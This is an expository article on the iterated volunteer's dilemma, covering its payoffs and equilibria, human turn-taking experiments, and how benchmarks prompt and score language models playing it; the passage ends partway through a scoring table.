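# The iterated volunteer's dilemma as a test of cooperation and turn-taking in language models

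## The volunteer's dilemma and how it differs from other social dilemmas

The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which everyone in a group gains a benefit if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer bears a cost smaller than that benefit. A standard example is a power cut in a street. The electricity company will repair the fault as soon as one resident phones, and a second call adds nothing. Phoning takes a little time and trouble, so every resident would rather a neighbour did it. If nobody calls, the power stays off, and each resident is worse off than if they had called. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a driver passes a broken traffic signal on a busy road and wonders whether to phone the authorities, knowing that many other commuters face the same choice.

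Much of this work recurs. Tham's doctoral thesis on how groups divide chores, *Ideal Burden-Sharing in a Heterogeneous Group and the Reality*, lists taking out the rubbish, ordering paper for the office copier and booking a place for a club to meet. People who face the same chore every week can take turns at it. This makes the iterated (repeated) volunteer's dilemma interesting, because the group has to work out who acts when, often with nobody in charge. Researchers have recently begun to run the game with language models in place of people. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs of a single round.

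### The payoffs

Diekmann (1985) named and formalized the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. He connected its worst outcome, in which nobody volunteers, with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to act less because others could act instead. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described this tendency in 1968.

In the volunteer's dilemma, each of n players decides whether to volunteer without knowing the others' decisions. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit B, including the volunteers. Each volunteer bears the full cost c, even if others also volunteer. If nobody volunteers, everyone receives zero. The cost is positive but smaller than the benefit (0 < c < B). If c were larger than B, a player would lose by volunteering even when nobody else was going to, so free-riding (taking the benefit while leaving the cost to others)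 would always be the better choice.

The table below, from *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), shows one player's payoff in a three-player game with B = 4 and c = 1.5. *COOPSHIFT* studied how training changes cooperation among copies of a language model.

| Own choice | No other volunteers | One other volunteers | Both others volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Do not volunteer | 0 | 4 | 4 |

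A volunteer always earns 2.5, while a player who holds back earns 4 if someone else volunteers and nothing if no one does. The game therefore has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best regardless of what the others do. Volunteering is the maximin choice because its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of holding back.

The three players' combined payoff is highest when exactly one of them volunteers. The total is 0 with no volunteers, 10.5 with one, 9 with two, and 7.5 with three. Each volunteer after the first therefore lowers the total by 1.5, and this loss is called redundant volunteering. A round in which nobody volunteers is a failed round, and provision means that at least one player volunteers.

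The same game can be written with different payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which tests whether language models keep public promises, uses a prompt in which a volunteer gets $0, a free-rider gets $1 if somebody else volunteers, and everyone gets −$5 if nobody does. Adding 5 to every figure turns this into the game above with B = 6 and c = 1, and it leaves the equilibria unchanged because the differences between payoffs stay the same. *The volunteer’s dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) uses a third version, in which animals spot a predator, an animal that gives an alarm call loses c, and every animal loses a if none calls. All three versions depend on the cost of volunteering divided by what each player loses when nobody volunteers. This cost ratio, c/B, is 0.375 in the table and about 0.17 in the dollar version. These ways of writing the payoffs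 are equivalent in game theory, but a language model receives different text in each case. Volunteering earns a profit in one version and nothing in another, and the model may not respond to both in the same way.

### Who volunteers?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the three-player game, this happens only when exactly one player volunteers. The volunteer would fall from 2.5 to 0 by withdrawing, and a free-rider would fall from 4 to 2.5 by joining in. If nobody volunteers, any player could go from 0 to 2.5 by volunteering. If two or three volunteer, any one of them could go from 2.5 to 4 by dropping out. The game therefore has three such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and a game with n players has n.

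All of these equilibria are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. They are also unequal, because the volunteer gets 2.5 and the others get 4. Each player therefore prefers the equilibria in which someone else volunteers, but the rules don't specify who that should be. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, point out that players who meet only once will find it hard to settle on one of these equilibria tacitly. This difficulty is called symmetry breaking, because players in identical positions have to choose different actions.

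There is one more equilibrium, and it treats the players alike. In a mixed equilibrium players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Let each player volunteer with probability p and hold back with probability q = 1 − p. A volunteer receives B − c for certain. A player who holds back receives B unless all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so holding back is worth B(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. A player has reason to leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same; otherwise the better one would be the right choice every time. Setting them equal gives

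B − c = B(1 − q^(n−1)), and therefore q^(n−1) = c/B.

The equilibrium probability of volunteering follows directly:

p = 1 − (c/B)^(1/(n−1)).

A round fails when all n players hold back, which has probability q^n, or (c/B)^(n/(n−1)).

In the example, q is the square root of 0.375, about 0.61, and p is about 0.39. About 23% of rounds fail, 44% have exactly one volunteer, and 33% have two or three. Each player can expect 2.5 points a round, because volunteering always earns 2.5 and both options have the same expected value in equilibrium.

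The mixed equilibrium pays each player 2.5, no more than the cautious choice of volunteering every time, a weakness Diekmann criticized in 1985. If exactly one player volunteered in each round and the cost fell evenly on all three over time, each would average 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Failed rounds account for about 0.8 of this one-point shortfall, and redundant volunteering accounts for about 0.2.

The mixed equilibrium is an unreliable predictor of what people do. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students at the University of Mannheim a questionnaire containing a single round of the game and analysed the 301 who passed a check of understanding. With two players, a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50 for both, the equilibrium has half of the players free-riding, but only 39% did. The gap grew when costs differed. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probability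 of volunteering has to keep the *other* player indifferent, so it depends on the other's cost. If volunteering costs one player 10 and the other 50, the lower-cost player should therefore free-ride half of the time and the higher-cost player only 10% of the time. Instead, 5% of students free-rode when they had the lower cost, and 81% when they had the higher one. They answered on paper with no live partner, but the direction of the effect is clear. The students used the visible difference in costs to settle who should volunteer, which identical players cannot do.

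The formula also implies that as a group grows, each player volunteers less often and the group more often ends up with no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments tend to support only the first implication.

Diekmann also considered a solution called superrationality. The players reason that, because they are identical, they will all arrive at the same probability of volunteering, so each picks the probability that would be best if everybody used it. The average payoff is then B(1 − q^n) − c(1 − q), which is highest when q^(n−1) = c/(nB). In the example, p rises to about 0.65, failed rounds drop to about 4%, and the average payoff increases to 2.85. This is not an equilibrium, because when the other two volunteer that often, a player who holds back can expect 3.5, one point more than a volunteer gets. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer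 to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely beforehand.

### Neighbouring games

Most research on cooperation, in people and in language models, uses other games, and its lessons do not all carry over to the volunteer's dilemma. The two-player comparison below shows where they fail. Every row uses a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1.5. "Acting" means volunteering in the first game, shovelling snow in the second and cooperating in the third, and each entry is the payoff to "you".

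| Game | Both act | Only you act | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Snowdrift | 3.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 0 |

The volunteer's dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma differ here only in the payoff to a player who acts alone. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives up 1.5 points gives the other player 4 and gets nothing from it, so acting alone produces the lowest payoff. Refusing leaves a player 1.5 points better off whatever the other does, so mutual refusal is the only equilibrium of a single round. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* ranks the payoffs in the general prisoner's dilemma from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual refusal, and cooperating with someone who refuses.

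The public goods game extends the same logic to larger groups. Players put money into a pot, the experimenter multiplies it, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they paid in. In an example from the textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, four players share a pot that the experimenter doubles, so a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar contributed. A self-interested player therefore keeps the dollar no matter how many others contribute, even though the group gains from every additional contributor.

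Both of those statements are false in the volunteer's dilemma. Even a selfish player does best by volunteering if sure that nobody else will, and a second volunteer adds nothing. Tham distinguishes two motives, greed (the temptation to free-ride on people who cooperate) and fear (the worry of ending up worse off by cooperating when nobody else does). The prisoner's dilemma involves both, but the volunteer's dilemma involves only greed, because a lone volunteer still does better than if nobody had volunteered. Volunteering is therefore weak evidence of altruism, since a cautious player may simply prefer a certain 2.5 to a gamble. A round in which nobody volunteers is a bad result even for entirely selfish players, because each of them would have gained by volunteering.

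The snowdrift game is much closer to the volunteer's dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes it as two people in a car stuck behind a bank of snow. Either can get out and shovel, and if both do, each does half of the work. Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, has the same order of payoffs. In all three games, a player should act if the other will not, and hold back if the other acts. In this respect Archetti is right to call the two-player volunteer's dilemma equivalent to the other two games, but the payoffs differ when both players act. Two shovellers each earn 3.25, more than the 2.5 a lone shoveller earns, whereas a volunteer earns the same amount whatever the other player does (*Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*).

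That single cell changes what a good outcome looks like. In Snowdrift the two players earn 6.5 between them whether one or both shovel, so they can be both efficient and fair in one round by shoveling together. In the volunteer's dilemma a second volunteer cuts the total from 6.5 to 5, so players need at least two rounds, swapping roles in between, to be both efficient and fair. In the mixed equilibrium, players act with probability 0.77 in Snowdrift and 0.625 in the volunteer's dilemma. Some models fall between the two games. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), for example, studies a game in which the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer.

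Battle of the Sexes is the usual example of a game in which players want to coordinate but disagree about how. A couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. In equilibrium they both choose the same event, whereas the equilibria of the volunteer's dilemma require the players to do different things. Relabeling the couple's options "insist" and "give way" removes this difference, since an equilibrium then needs one of each. Even so, a couple who both give way end up apart, while two volunteers waste some effort but still get the benefit. In the volunteer's dilemma, too many volunteers hurt the group much less than too few.

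### What "cooperation" means in this game

Studies that compare several games usually use the cooperation rate as a common measure. This is the share of decisions that take the action labelled cooperative, which in the volunteer's dilemma is volunteering. Liu and colleagues use this measure but caution that it records how willing players are to supply the benefit, while the group's success depends on getting the benefit from a single volunteer. The patterns below, all calculated for three players with B = 4 and c = 1.5, show how much the cooperation rate and the group's success can diverge.

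| Pattern of play | Cooperation rate | Failed rounds | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always volunteers | 100% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Each volunteers at random, p = 0.65 | 65% | 4% | 2.85 |
| Each volunteers at random, p = 0.39 (equilibrium) | 39% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Each volunteers at random, p = 0.33 | 33% | 30% | 2.31 |
| Exactly one volunteers, cost shared evenly over time | 33% | 0% | 3.5 |

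A group whose members all volunteer in every round earns no more than it would at the mixed equilibrium. The best and worst patterns in the table both have a cooperation rate of 33%, but exactly one player volunteers per round in the best, while volunteering is left to chance in the worst. Two of the three players in the best pattern "defect" in every round, and the group would earn less if either of them volunteered too. A rise in the cooperation rate can therefore be good or bad, and telling which requires counting the failed rounds and the redundant volunteers.

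### Language models as players

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to calculate how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in the text it has received. It writes by selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The text that a user or experimenter supplies is called the prompt.

To have a model play, experimenters write the rules and payoffs into a prompt and ask for a choice. Their software extracts the decision from the reply, waits until it has one from every player, and calculates the payoffs. In a repeated game, it then adds the results to the next prompt. The model ordinarily keeps no record of its own between rounds, so it can consider only the visible history, which is the past rounds that the experimenters chose to include. Some experimenters ask only for the decision, but Liu and colleagues have the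 model write a rationale before selecting an action.

In self-play every player is a copy of the same model. This is convenient, and it brings the problem of symmetry breaking back in an unusually pure form, because the players have the same training as well as the same payoffs. How differently the copies can behave depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the selection of each word. At temperature 1 the program follows the model's calculated probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options: if "volunteer" is three times as likely as "do not volunteer" at temperature 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5 and nearly five times as likely at 0.7, the value that Liu and colleagues use. At temperature 0 the program always selects the likeliest word. (When the model writes a rationale first, the setting acts on every word of it,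 and its effect on the final choice is harder to trace.)

Three copies of a model that receive identical prompts at temperature 0 will give identical answers, barring small numerical differences in the computation, so either all three volunteer or none does. At a higher temperature their answers can differ by chance. The copies then resemble players who all volunteer with the same probability, though not necessarily the equilibrium one, and with B = 4 and c = 1.5 such players cannot average more than 2.85. To reach 3.5, the average when exactly one player volunteers, the copies need something to distinguish them, such as a player number in the prompt or a record of earlier rounds in which they happened to act differently.

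## Why taking turns solves the repeated game, and what people do

Players who meet repeatedly can reach the 3.5-point average by taking turns. If Ann, Ben and Cara play the game with B = 4 and c = 1.5, Ann can volunteer in round 1, Ben in round 2 and Cara in round 3, after which the order repeats. In every three rounds, each player earns 2.5 points once and 4 points twice, for a total of 10.5.

### Why a rotation needs no threats

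This arrangement is stable if no player can gain by breaking it. Assume first that each player sticks to the schedule whatever the others have done. Each round of the rotation is an equilibrium of the single game, so Ann loses points if she holds back in round 1, and Ben loses points if he volunteers alongside her. Neither can make up the loss later, because the others' future choices don't depend on what happened in round 1. The same is true of every player in every round, so the rotation is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

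Taking turns is an equilibrium however patient the players are. Game theorists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, where a point in the next round is worth δ points now. The rotation is an equilibrium at every value of δ, even for players who care only about the current round. It is also an equilibrium when the players know which round is the last.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is different, because cooperating is never a player's best choice within a round. In the two-player version described earlier, two cooperators get 2.5 each, but either could get 4 by refusing. Only the prospect of a later loss can hold them back. One strategy that creates this prospect is the grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody refuses and then refuses forever. Against it, continued cooperation is worth 2.5 + 2.5δ + 2.5δ² + …, or 2.5/(1 − δ), while refusing brings 4 once and nothing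 afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as refusing only if δ is at least 0.375. If the players know which round is the last, the threat fails however patient they are. Both refuse in the last round because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Since they will refuse then whatever happens, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

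Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, make the same distinction within a family of two-player games in which the combined payoff is highest when the players choose different actions. Taking turns in such a game always gives one player the worse role for a round. In the volunteer's dilemma, which they call the best-shot public good game, that player still does better by accepting the role than by refusing it, so alternation can be an equilibrium at any discount factor. They also study an unusual prisoner's dilemma in which the combined payoff is highest when only one player cooperates. The lone cooperator would gain by defecting, so alternation lasts only if both players are patient enough to wait for the better turn.

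The argument assumes that every round is the same game. Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021) dropped that assumption in *Formal Methods for an Iterated Volunteer's Dilemma*. They used PRISM, a program that checks a model's properties by searching its possible states, to analyze a three-player variant in which gains carry over. Each player starts with 100 units and gives up none, half or all of them, and the group benefits only if the gifts reach 200. If two players give everything in round 1, they end the round with 100 each and the free-rider ends with 200, so the three enter round 2 in different positions. The analysis covers at most four rounds, because a fifth would have produced about 7 million possible states. It has little bearing on rotation in the ordinary game, because no single player in this variant can supply the benefit at the start.

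Any sequence with exactly one volunteer in each round is an equilibrium, whether the three players rotate, follow an irregular order or have Ann volunteer every time. Over ten rounds there are 3^10, or 59,049, such sequences, and the equilibrium argument does not determine which one the players will follow. The repeated volunteer's dilemma therefore mainly tests whether players can agree on who acts when, while the repeated prisoner's dilemma mainly tests whether they can deter cheating.

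Enforcement matters again once players react to one another. Suppose Ann skips her turn, and Ben and Cara respond by covering her later turns. She loses 2.5 points in the failed round but saves 1.5 at each later turn, so she is ahead after two such turns. The more patient she is, the more she gains by holding out, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma patience helps cooperation. Ben and Cara can stop her by refusing to cover her turns, but they each lose 4 points in every round that fails as a result.

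### Other ways to divide the work

A group can also leave the work to one member, or have everybody volunteer every time. The table gives each player's earnings over three rounds.

| Pattern | Ann | Ben | Cara | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each volunteers once | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Ann always volunteers | 7.5 | 12 | 12 | 31.5 |
| All three always volunteer | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

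Solitary volunteering, in which one player always volunteers, earns the group as much as rotation does. It is also simpler, because the players only have to decide once who will volunteer. But if that player is Ann, she falls 4.5 points further behind the others every three rounds. When everybody volunteers, the shares are equal, but the group wastes 9 points.

Threats of punishment cannot keep everybody volunteering either. Any player can guarantee 2.5 a round by volunteering, whatever the others do, and that is exactly what each player gets when everybody volunteers. A player who drops out gets 4 in that round and can still secure 2.5 in every later round.

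This changes if the volunteers split the cost equally, a variant that Weesie and Franzen (1998) analysed in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*. The group then loses 1.5 points whether one, two or three players volunteer, so every outcome is efficient unless nobody volunteers. If everyone volunteers, each player loses 0.5 points and earns 3.5, the same as the average from rotation. Copies of a model that always give the same answer could therefore reach 3.5 in this version, though not in the ordinary game. Universal volunteering is still not an equilibrium of a single round, because a player who drops out gets 4.

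*On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how patient players must be to sustain each number of volunteers. With one volunteer, they need no patience, as in the ordinary game. The required discount factor, a measure of patience, is highest with two volunteers and falls as more players volunteer and as the group grows.

Two is the hardest number of volunteers to sustain, and a simple case shows why. Suppose that k players share the cost, and that anyone who drops out has to volunteer alone forever after. Dropping out saves a player c/k once, but the punishment adds c − c/k to that player's cost in every later round. Staying in is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/k, which is one half with two volunteers and one third with three. With two, each player saves more by dropping out and loses less by bearing the whole cost later. Amir and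 colleagues conclude that the best arrangement is for everyone to volunteer, when equality and ease of coordination are considered along with efficiency. If the players share the cost, they don't have to choose a volunteer, but they need patience and a believable threat of punishment.

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian find that when the cost falls steeply with each extra volunteer, leaving volunteering to chance can be more efficient than having a single volunteer.

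Players with unequal costs have to choose between efficiency and fairness. Tham works through a game of 21 rounds in which everyone gets 80 tokens whenever somebody volunteers. Volunteering costs one player 10 tokens and the other two 50. The group earns most, 4,830 tokens, if the low-cost player volunteers every time. If that player volunteers 15 times and the others three times each, each player spends 150 tokens and the total drops to 4,590. Taking seven turns each lowers the total further, to 4,270, and is also unfair, because the high-cost players end up with 1,330 each and the low-cost player with 1,610.

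### Getting started

Before identical players can take turns, one of them has to go first. If n players each volunteer independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one does so is

np(1 − p)^(n−1).

If each of n players independently volunteers with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is largest when p = 1/n. With two players, this chance is at best 1/2, so they wait two rounds on average for a lone volunteer. With five players, it is at best about 0.41, and the average wait is about 2.4 rounds.

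With two players, one such round settles the order, since the other player goes next. In a larger group, it settles only who goes first, and the remaining players are still in identical positions. If everyone who has had a turn sits out while the rest keep choosing at random, always with the best probability, the delays add up as shown in the last column of the table.

| Players | Best p | Chance of exactly one volunteer | Average rounds to the first lone volunteer | Average rounds until the whole order is settled |
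|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 21.8 |

Self-interested players may choose worse probabilities than these. If the cost of volunteering is a tenth of the benefit, the mixed equilibrium of a single two-player round has each player volunteering 90% of the time. Both then volunteer in 81% of rounds, and they wait 5.6 rounds on average for a lone volunteer. A lower cost can therefore lengthen the wait, because both players volunteer more often.

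Lau and Mui make this trial and error part of the strategy. Both players choose at random until exactly one of them volunteers. From then on, each does what the other did in the previous round, so they alternate, and any departure sends them back to choosing at random. Lau and Mui show that at most one version of this strategy is an equilibrium in a given game, and that in it both players volunteer with the same probability in the random rounds. With B = 4, c = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, their equations give a 63% chance of volunteering in the opening rounds, compared with 62.5% in a single-round game, so the prospect of taking turns later hardly changes how the players begin. It takes about 2.1 rounds on average for exactly one player to volunteer.

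Players can avoid the wait if they all act on the same difference between them. Seat numbers are enough if everyone expects player 1 to start and the others to follow in order. Players can also use the record of past rounds, with whoever has gone longest without volunteering going next, but this rule cannot rank players who have never volunteered. If one player has a lower cost of volunteering, that player is an obvious choice to go first, but the group then has a reason to leave the job to them for good. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. It helps only if each player expects the others to use it too.

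### What people do

People take turns when the game repeats, most readily when their costs are equal. Kloosterman and Mago (2023), in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, had pairs play under three cost treatments. When both players faced the same cost, turn-taking was the dominant pattern. When one player always had the higher cost, behavior varied widely across pairs, though the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer. In the third treatment, chance decided who had the higher cost. Having the lower-cost player volunteer would then have been both efficient and fair over time, but the pairs followed this rule only imperfectly.

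Players form other habits when each knows only their own cost. Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, studied a related two-player game in which the pair does best if only one player enters, and each player privately knows what entering is worth to them. Players tended to take turns when these values varied little, but when the values varied a lot, they entered only if their own value passed a cutoff.

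Groups of three show a similar split. In *Take one for the team!* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2016), groups with equal costs took turns, while in groups with unequal costs the member with the lowest cost did most of the volunteering. *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2020) repeated the comparison with 192 people in Utrecht, again in groups of three. Everyone received 80 cents if somebody volunteered. Volunteering cost 50 cents, but in half the groups one "strong" member paid only 30. Participants knew the game would last between 30 and 60 rounds (it lasted 48), and after each round they saw what every member had done.

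Przepiorka and colleagues measured the share of rounds that belonged to a regular pattern, which had to last at least three rounds with exactly one volunteer in each. A group that showed no pattern for 15 rounds and then rotated perfectly for the remaining 33 would score 69% for turn-taking. Groups with equal costs averaged 34% for turn-taking among all three members and 6% for solitary volunteering. Groups with a strong member averaged 7% for three-way turn-taking and 30% for solitary volunteering by the strong member.

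Turn-taking was the most common pattern in the equal-cost groups, but regular patterns, including alternation between just two of the three members, covered at most 44% of rounds. The groups had much to gain from coordinating better, since a perfect rotation pays each player an average of about 63 cents, compared with 30 cents in the game's mixed equilibrium, where about half of all rounds fail.

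Before the game, each participant divided money between themselves and a stranger in six small tasks, and Przepiorka and colleagues grouped people with similar scores. They expected the more generous groups to take turns more often, but mostly generous groups spent about 9 percentage points fewer rounds taking turns than mostly self-interested ones. This is probably because more than one person volunteered in the same round more often in generous groups. They estimated that this happened in round 5 in 32% of the generous equal-cost groups, compared with 23% of the self-interested ones. A second study, which assigned people to groups at random, found a relationship in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The finding is tentative, but it fits the payoffs, because a player who is always ready to volunteer still has to learn when to let someone else do it.

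That second study, with 240 people, also tested what makes a group settle on one member. Some groups had one member with a lower cost, some had one with a higher cost of 60 cents, and some had equal costs but showed one member's decisions in pink and the others' in blue. The special role either stayed with the same person or moved at random each round. The table gives the average share of rounds in each pattern, with the first row taken from the first study.

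| Member who stood out | Role | All three take turns | That member volunteers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Fixed | 7% | 30% |
| Lower cost | Random | 1% | 54% |
| Pink | Fixed | 42% | 0% |
| Pink | Random | 25% | 18% |
| Higher cost | Fixed | 32% | 1% |
| Higher cost | Random | 27% | 2% |

When the pink role made the same person stand out in every round, no group settled on that person as its regular volunteer. This is understandable, because the arrangement would have been unfair and saved nothing. When the role moved at random, having the pink member volunteer would have been fair and efficient, but groups did this in only 18% of rounds. The strongest pattern, at 54%, appeared when the lower cost moved between members, which made the cheapest choice in each round fair in the long run. The comparison with the higher-cost role is less even, because that member paid only 10 cents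 more than the others, while the lower-cost member paid 20 cents less.

People may take turns in the volunteer's dilemma because they care about fairness or are used to taking turns in daily life, without having worked out the equilibrium argument. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) found that people also take turns in fixed-length repeated games where a selfish player would refuse the worse role every time.

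Simple trial-and-error learning can also produce turn-taking. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022) describes simulations in which three artificial agents played the 80-cent game for 150 rounds. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually chose the option with the highest estimate, without modelling what the others were thinking. Agents that decided one round at a time, based only on their own last two choices, hardly ever arrived at a three-way rotation. Agents that chose short plans, such as waiting two rounds and then volunteering, learned to rotate almost perfectly. The simulations came closest to human behaviour when the agents gave little weight to future rewards, which is consistent with the idea that rotation doesn't require patience. However, the planning agents were slower than people and sometimes took 100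 rounds to settle into a stable order.

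## How the game is set up for language models and scored

People who played the repeated game often took turns, though seldom perfectly. To test whether language models do the same, experimenters have to describe the game in text, and their wording affects what the players can use to coordinate. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete example. This benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, contains 24 games, including a volunteer's dilemma with five players, ten rounds, a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3.

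The cost ratio is 0.375, as in the three-player example, but the other figures change because the group has five players. The group earns 37 points in a round with one volunteer and 25 in a round where all five volunteer. In the mixed equilibrium, each player volunteers with probability 0.22, and about 29% of rounds fail. If the players rotated perfectly over the ten rounds, each would volunteer twice and earn 74 points, for a group total of 370.

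### One round as a model receives it

Xie and colleagues use one prompt template for all 24 games and fill in the details of each. The prompt opens by describing the model as an expert strategic agent, naming the game, and giving the goal of maximizing its own total payoff across all rounds. It then gives the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and whether the players may send messages. The rest of the prompt changes as the game goes on and contains the current round number, everyone's past actions and cumulative payoffs, and any earlier messages.

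Suppose that the model plays as Dan, and that Ann, Ben and Cara volunteered alone in rounds 1, 2 and 3 respectively. In round 4, Dan's prompt shows that Dan and the fifth player, Eve, have held back for three rounds and have 24 points each, while Ann, Ben and Cara have each volunteered once and have 21. Nothing in the rules makes it Dan's turn rather than Eve's. If Dan volunteers alone, Dan gets 5 points and the others get 8, which brings Eve to 32 and everyone else to 29. The software adds this result to all five prompts for round 5, when Eve is the only player who has not yet volunteered.

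The model must reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, giving a message to the other players, an action, and a rationale of at most 120 tokens (words or word fragments). The rationale should cover the model's beliefs about the others' strategies, its plan, and why its action maximizes its expected total. If the software cannot find a valid action, the whole episode scores zero, so a formatting error can look like very bad play.

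The order of the fields matters because a rationale can influence the action only if the model writes it first, as it does in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. It matters less for reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they reply. For other models, two studies could get different results because of the reply format alone.

Each player also sends its message and its action in the same reply. Unless the software collects messages separately, the other players can read a message only after making their own choices for that round. Dan's message in round 4 could therefore help the group only from round 5 onward. Experimenters who want to test promises collect announcements before asking for choices.

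### Design choices that change the test

If the prompt names the volunteer's dilemma, a model trained on the large literature about the game may recall a recommended solution instead of working one out. The word "volunteer" also has a moral connotation that "option A" lacks. Xie and colleagues always name the game, so their results cannot show how much the name matters.

Experimenters can measure such effects by changing the wording while keeping the strategic problem the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a test of this kind that multiplies every payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor and compares behaviour across languages. A player who responds only to the structure of the payoffs should behave the same way in every version.

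Player numbers or names give identical copies a way to settle who goes first. Players can let whoever has waited longest go next only if the prompt lists each player's past actions. If the prompt gives only the number of volunteers in each round, Ann cannot tell whether Ben and Cara have each had a turn or Ben has had two. She could still keep an existing rotation going by volunteering three rounds after her last turn, but she would find it harder to help start one.

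Announcing the last round should matter less in the volunteer's dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, because taking turns does not depend on punishment. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when no punishment could follow. Liu and colleagues found only a small difference in the volunteer's dilemma when they showed models the same past records and asked for a single choice. The models volunteered 78.3% of the time when told the round was final and 81.3% when told there was a 99% chance of another.

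Models may differ in how they use knowledge of the number of rounds. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) gave players different personalities in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The personalities had nearly opposite effects on Mistral Large and Llama players, especially when the players knew the number of rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, the number of rounds also determines whether players can share the work equally. Over ten rounds, five players can each volunteer twice, but in a group of three, someone has to volunteer a fourth time. If the players know the number of rounds in advance, they may disagree about who that should be.

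The stated goal changes when a player should volunteer. With three players, B = 4 and c = 1.5, volunteering adds 12 points to the group's total if nobody else volunteers, and costs 1.5 either way. A player who wants the highest group total should volunteer if the chance that nobody else will is above 12.5%. For a player who wants the highest personal total, the threshold is 37.5%.

If all three players have the group goal and volunteer with probability 0.65, the chance that the other two both hold back is 12.5%. Each player is then indifferent between volunteering and holding back, so the probability that Diekmann derived from superrationality becomes an equilibrium. The players still have to work out who should volunteer, but they no longer gain by leaving it to somebody else. A high cooperation rate under a group goal is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than the same rate under a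 personal goal.

Xie and colleagues run the game both with and without communication between players. Players who can talk can agree on a rota, and the game then tests whether they keep to it. Otherwise, they have to find a pattern from one another's actions.

The choice of partners determines whether a result describes one player or a whole group. Liu and colleagues use self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. The copies may fail to take turns because the model cannot follow a pattern, or because identical players never start one. Xie and colleagues instead match each model with a pool of opponents that includes other models and programs with fixed rules. This tests a wider range of situations, but each score then depends partly on the opponents.

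Scripted partners make it easier to tell whether a model responds to others at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses them in a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a shared fund and risk losing what they have left if the fund misses its target. With some scripts, every contribution was a loss, so the best response was to contribute nothing. No model did this, and two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

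The same method would suit the volunteer's dilemma. Two scripted partners could cover rounds 1 and 2, leave round 3 to the model, and repeat the pattern. A model that followed the pattern would learn to volunteer only in rounds 3, 6 and 9, while one that tended to volunteer regardless would also do so in the covered rounds.

### How M3-Bench scores the game

Xie and colleagues combine four equally weighted quantities into a behaviour score from 0 to 100. The score rises with volunteer frequency and group payoff, and falls with failed rounds and role specialization, which they define as the entropy of the volunteers' identities.

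Entropy measures how evenly volunteering is spread across the group, so it is highest when everyone volunteers equally often. Taken literally, the definition penalizes a group for sharing the work, but the name "role specialization" suggests the penalty is meant for leaving the work to one member. The table gives the whole group's score under each reading, with the group's payoff counted as a share of the best possible total.

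| Pattern over ten rounds | Volunteer frequency | Share of best total | Score if sharing is rewarded | Score if sharing is penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rotation | 20% | 100% | 80 | 55 |
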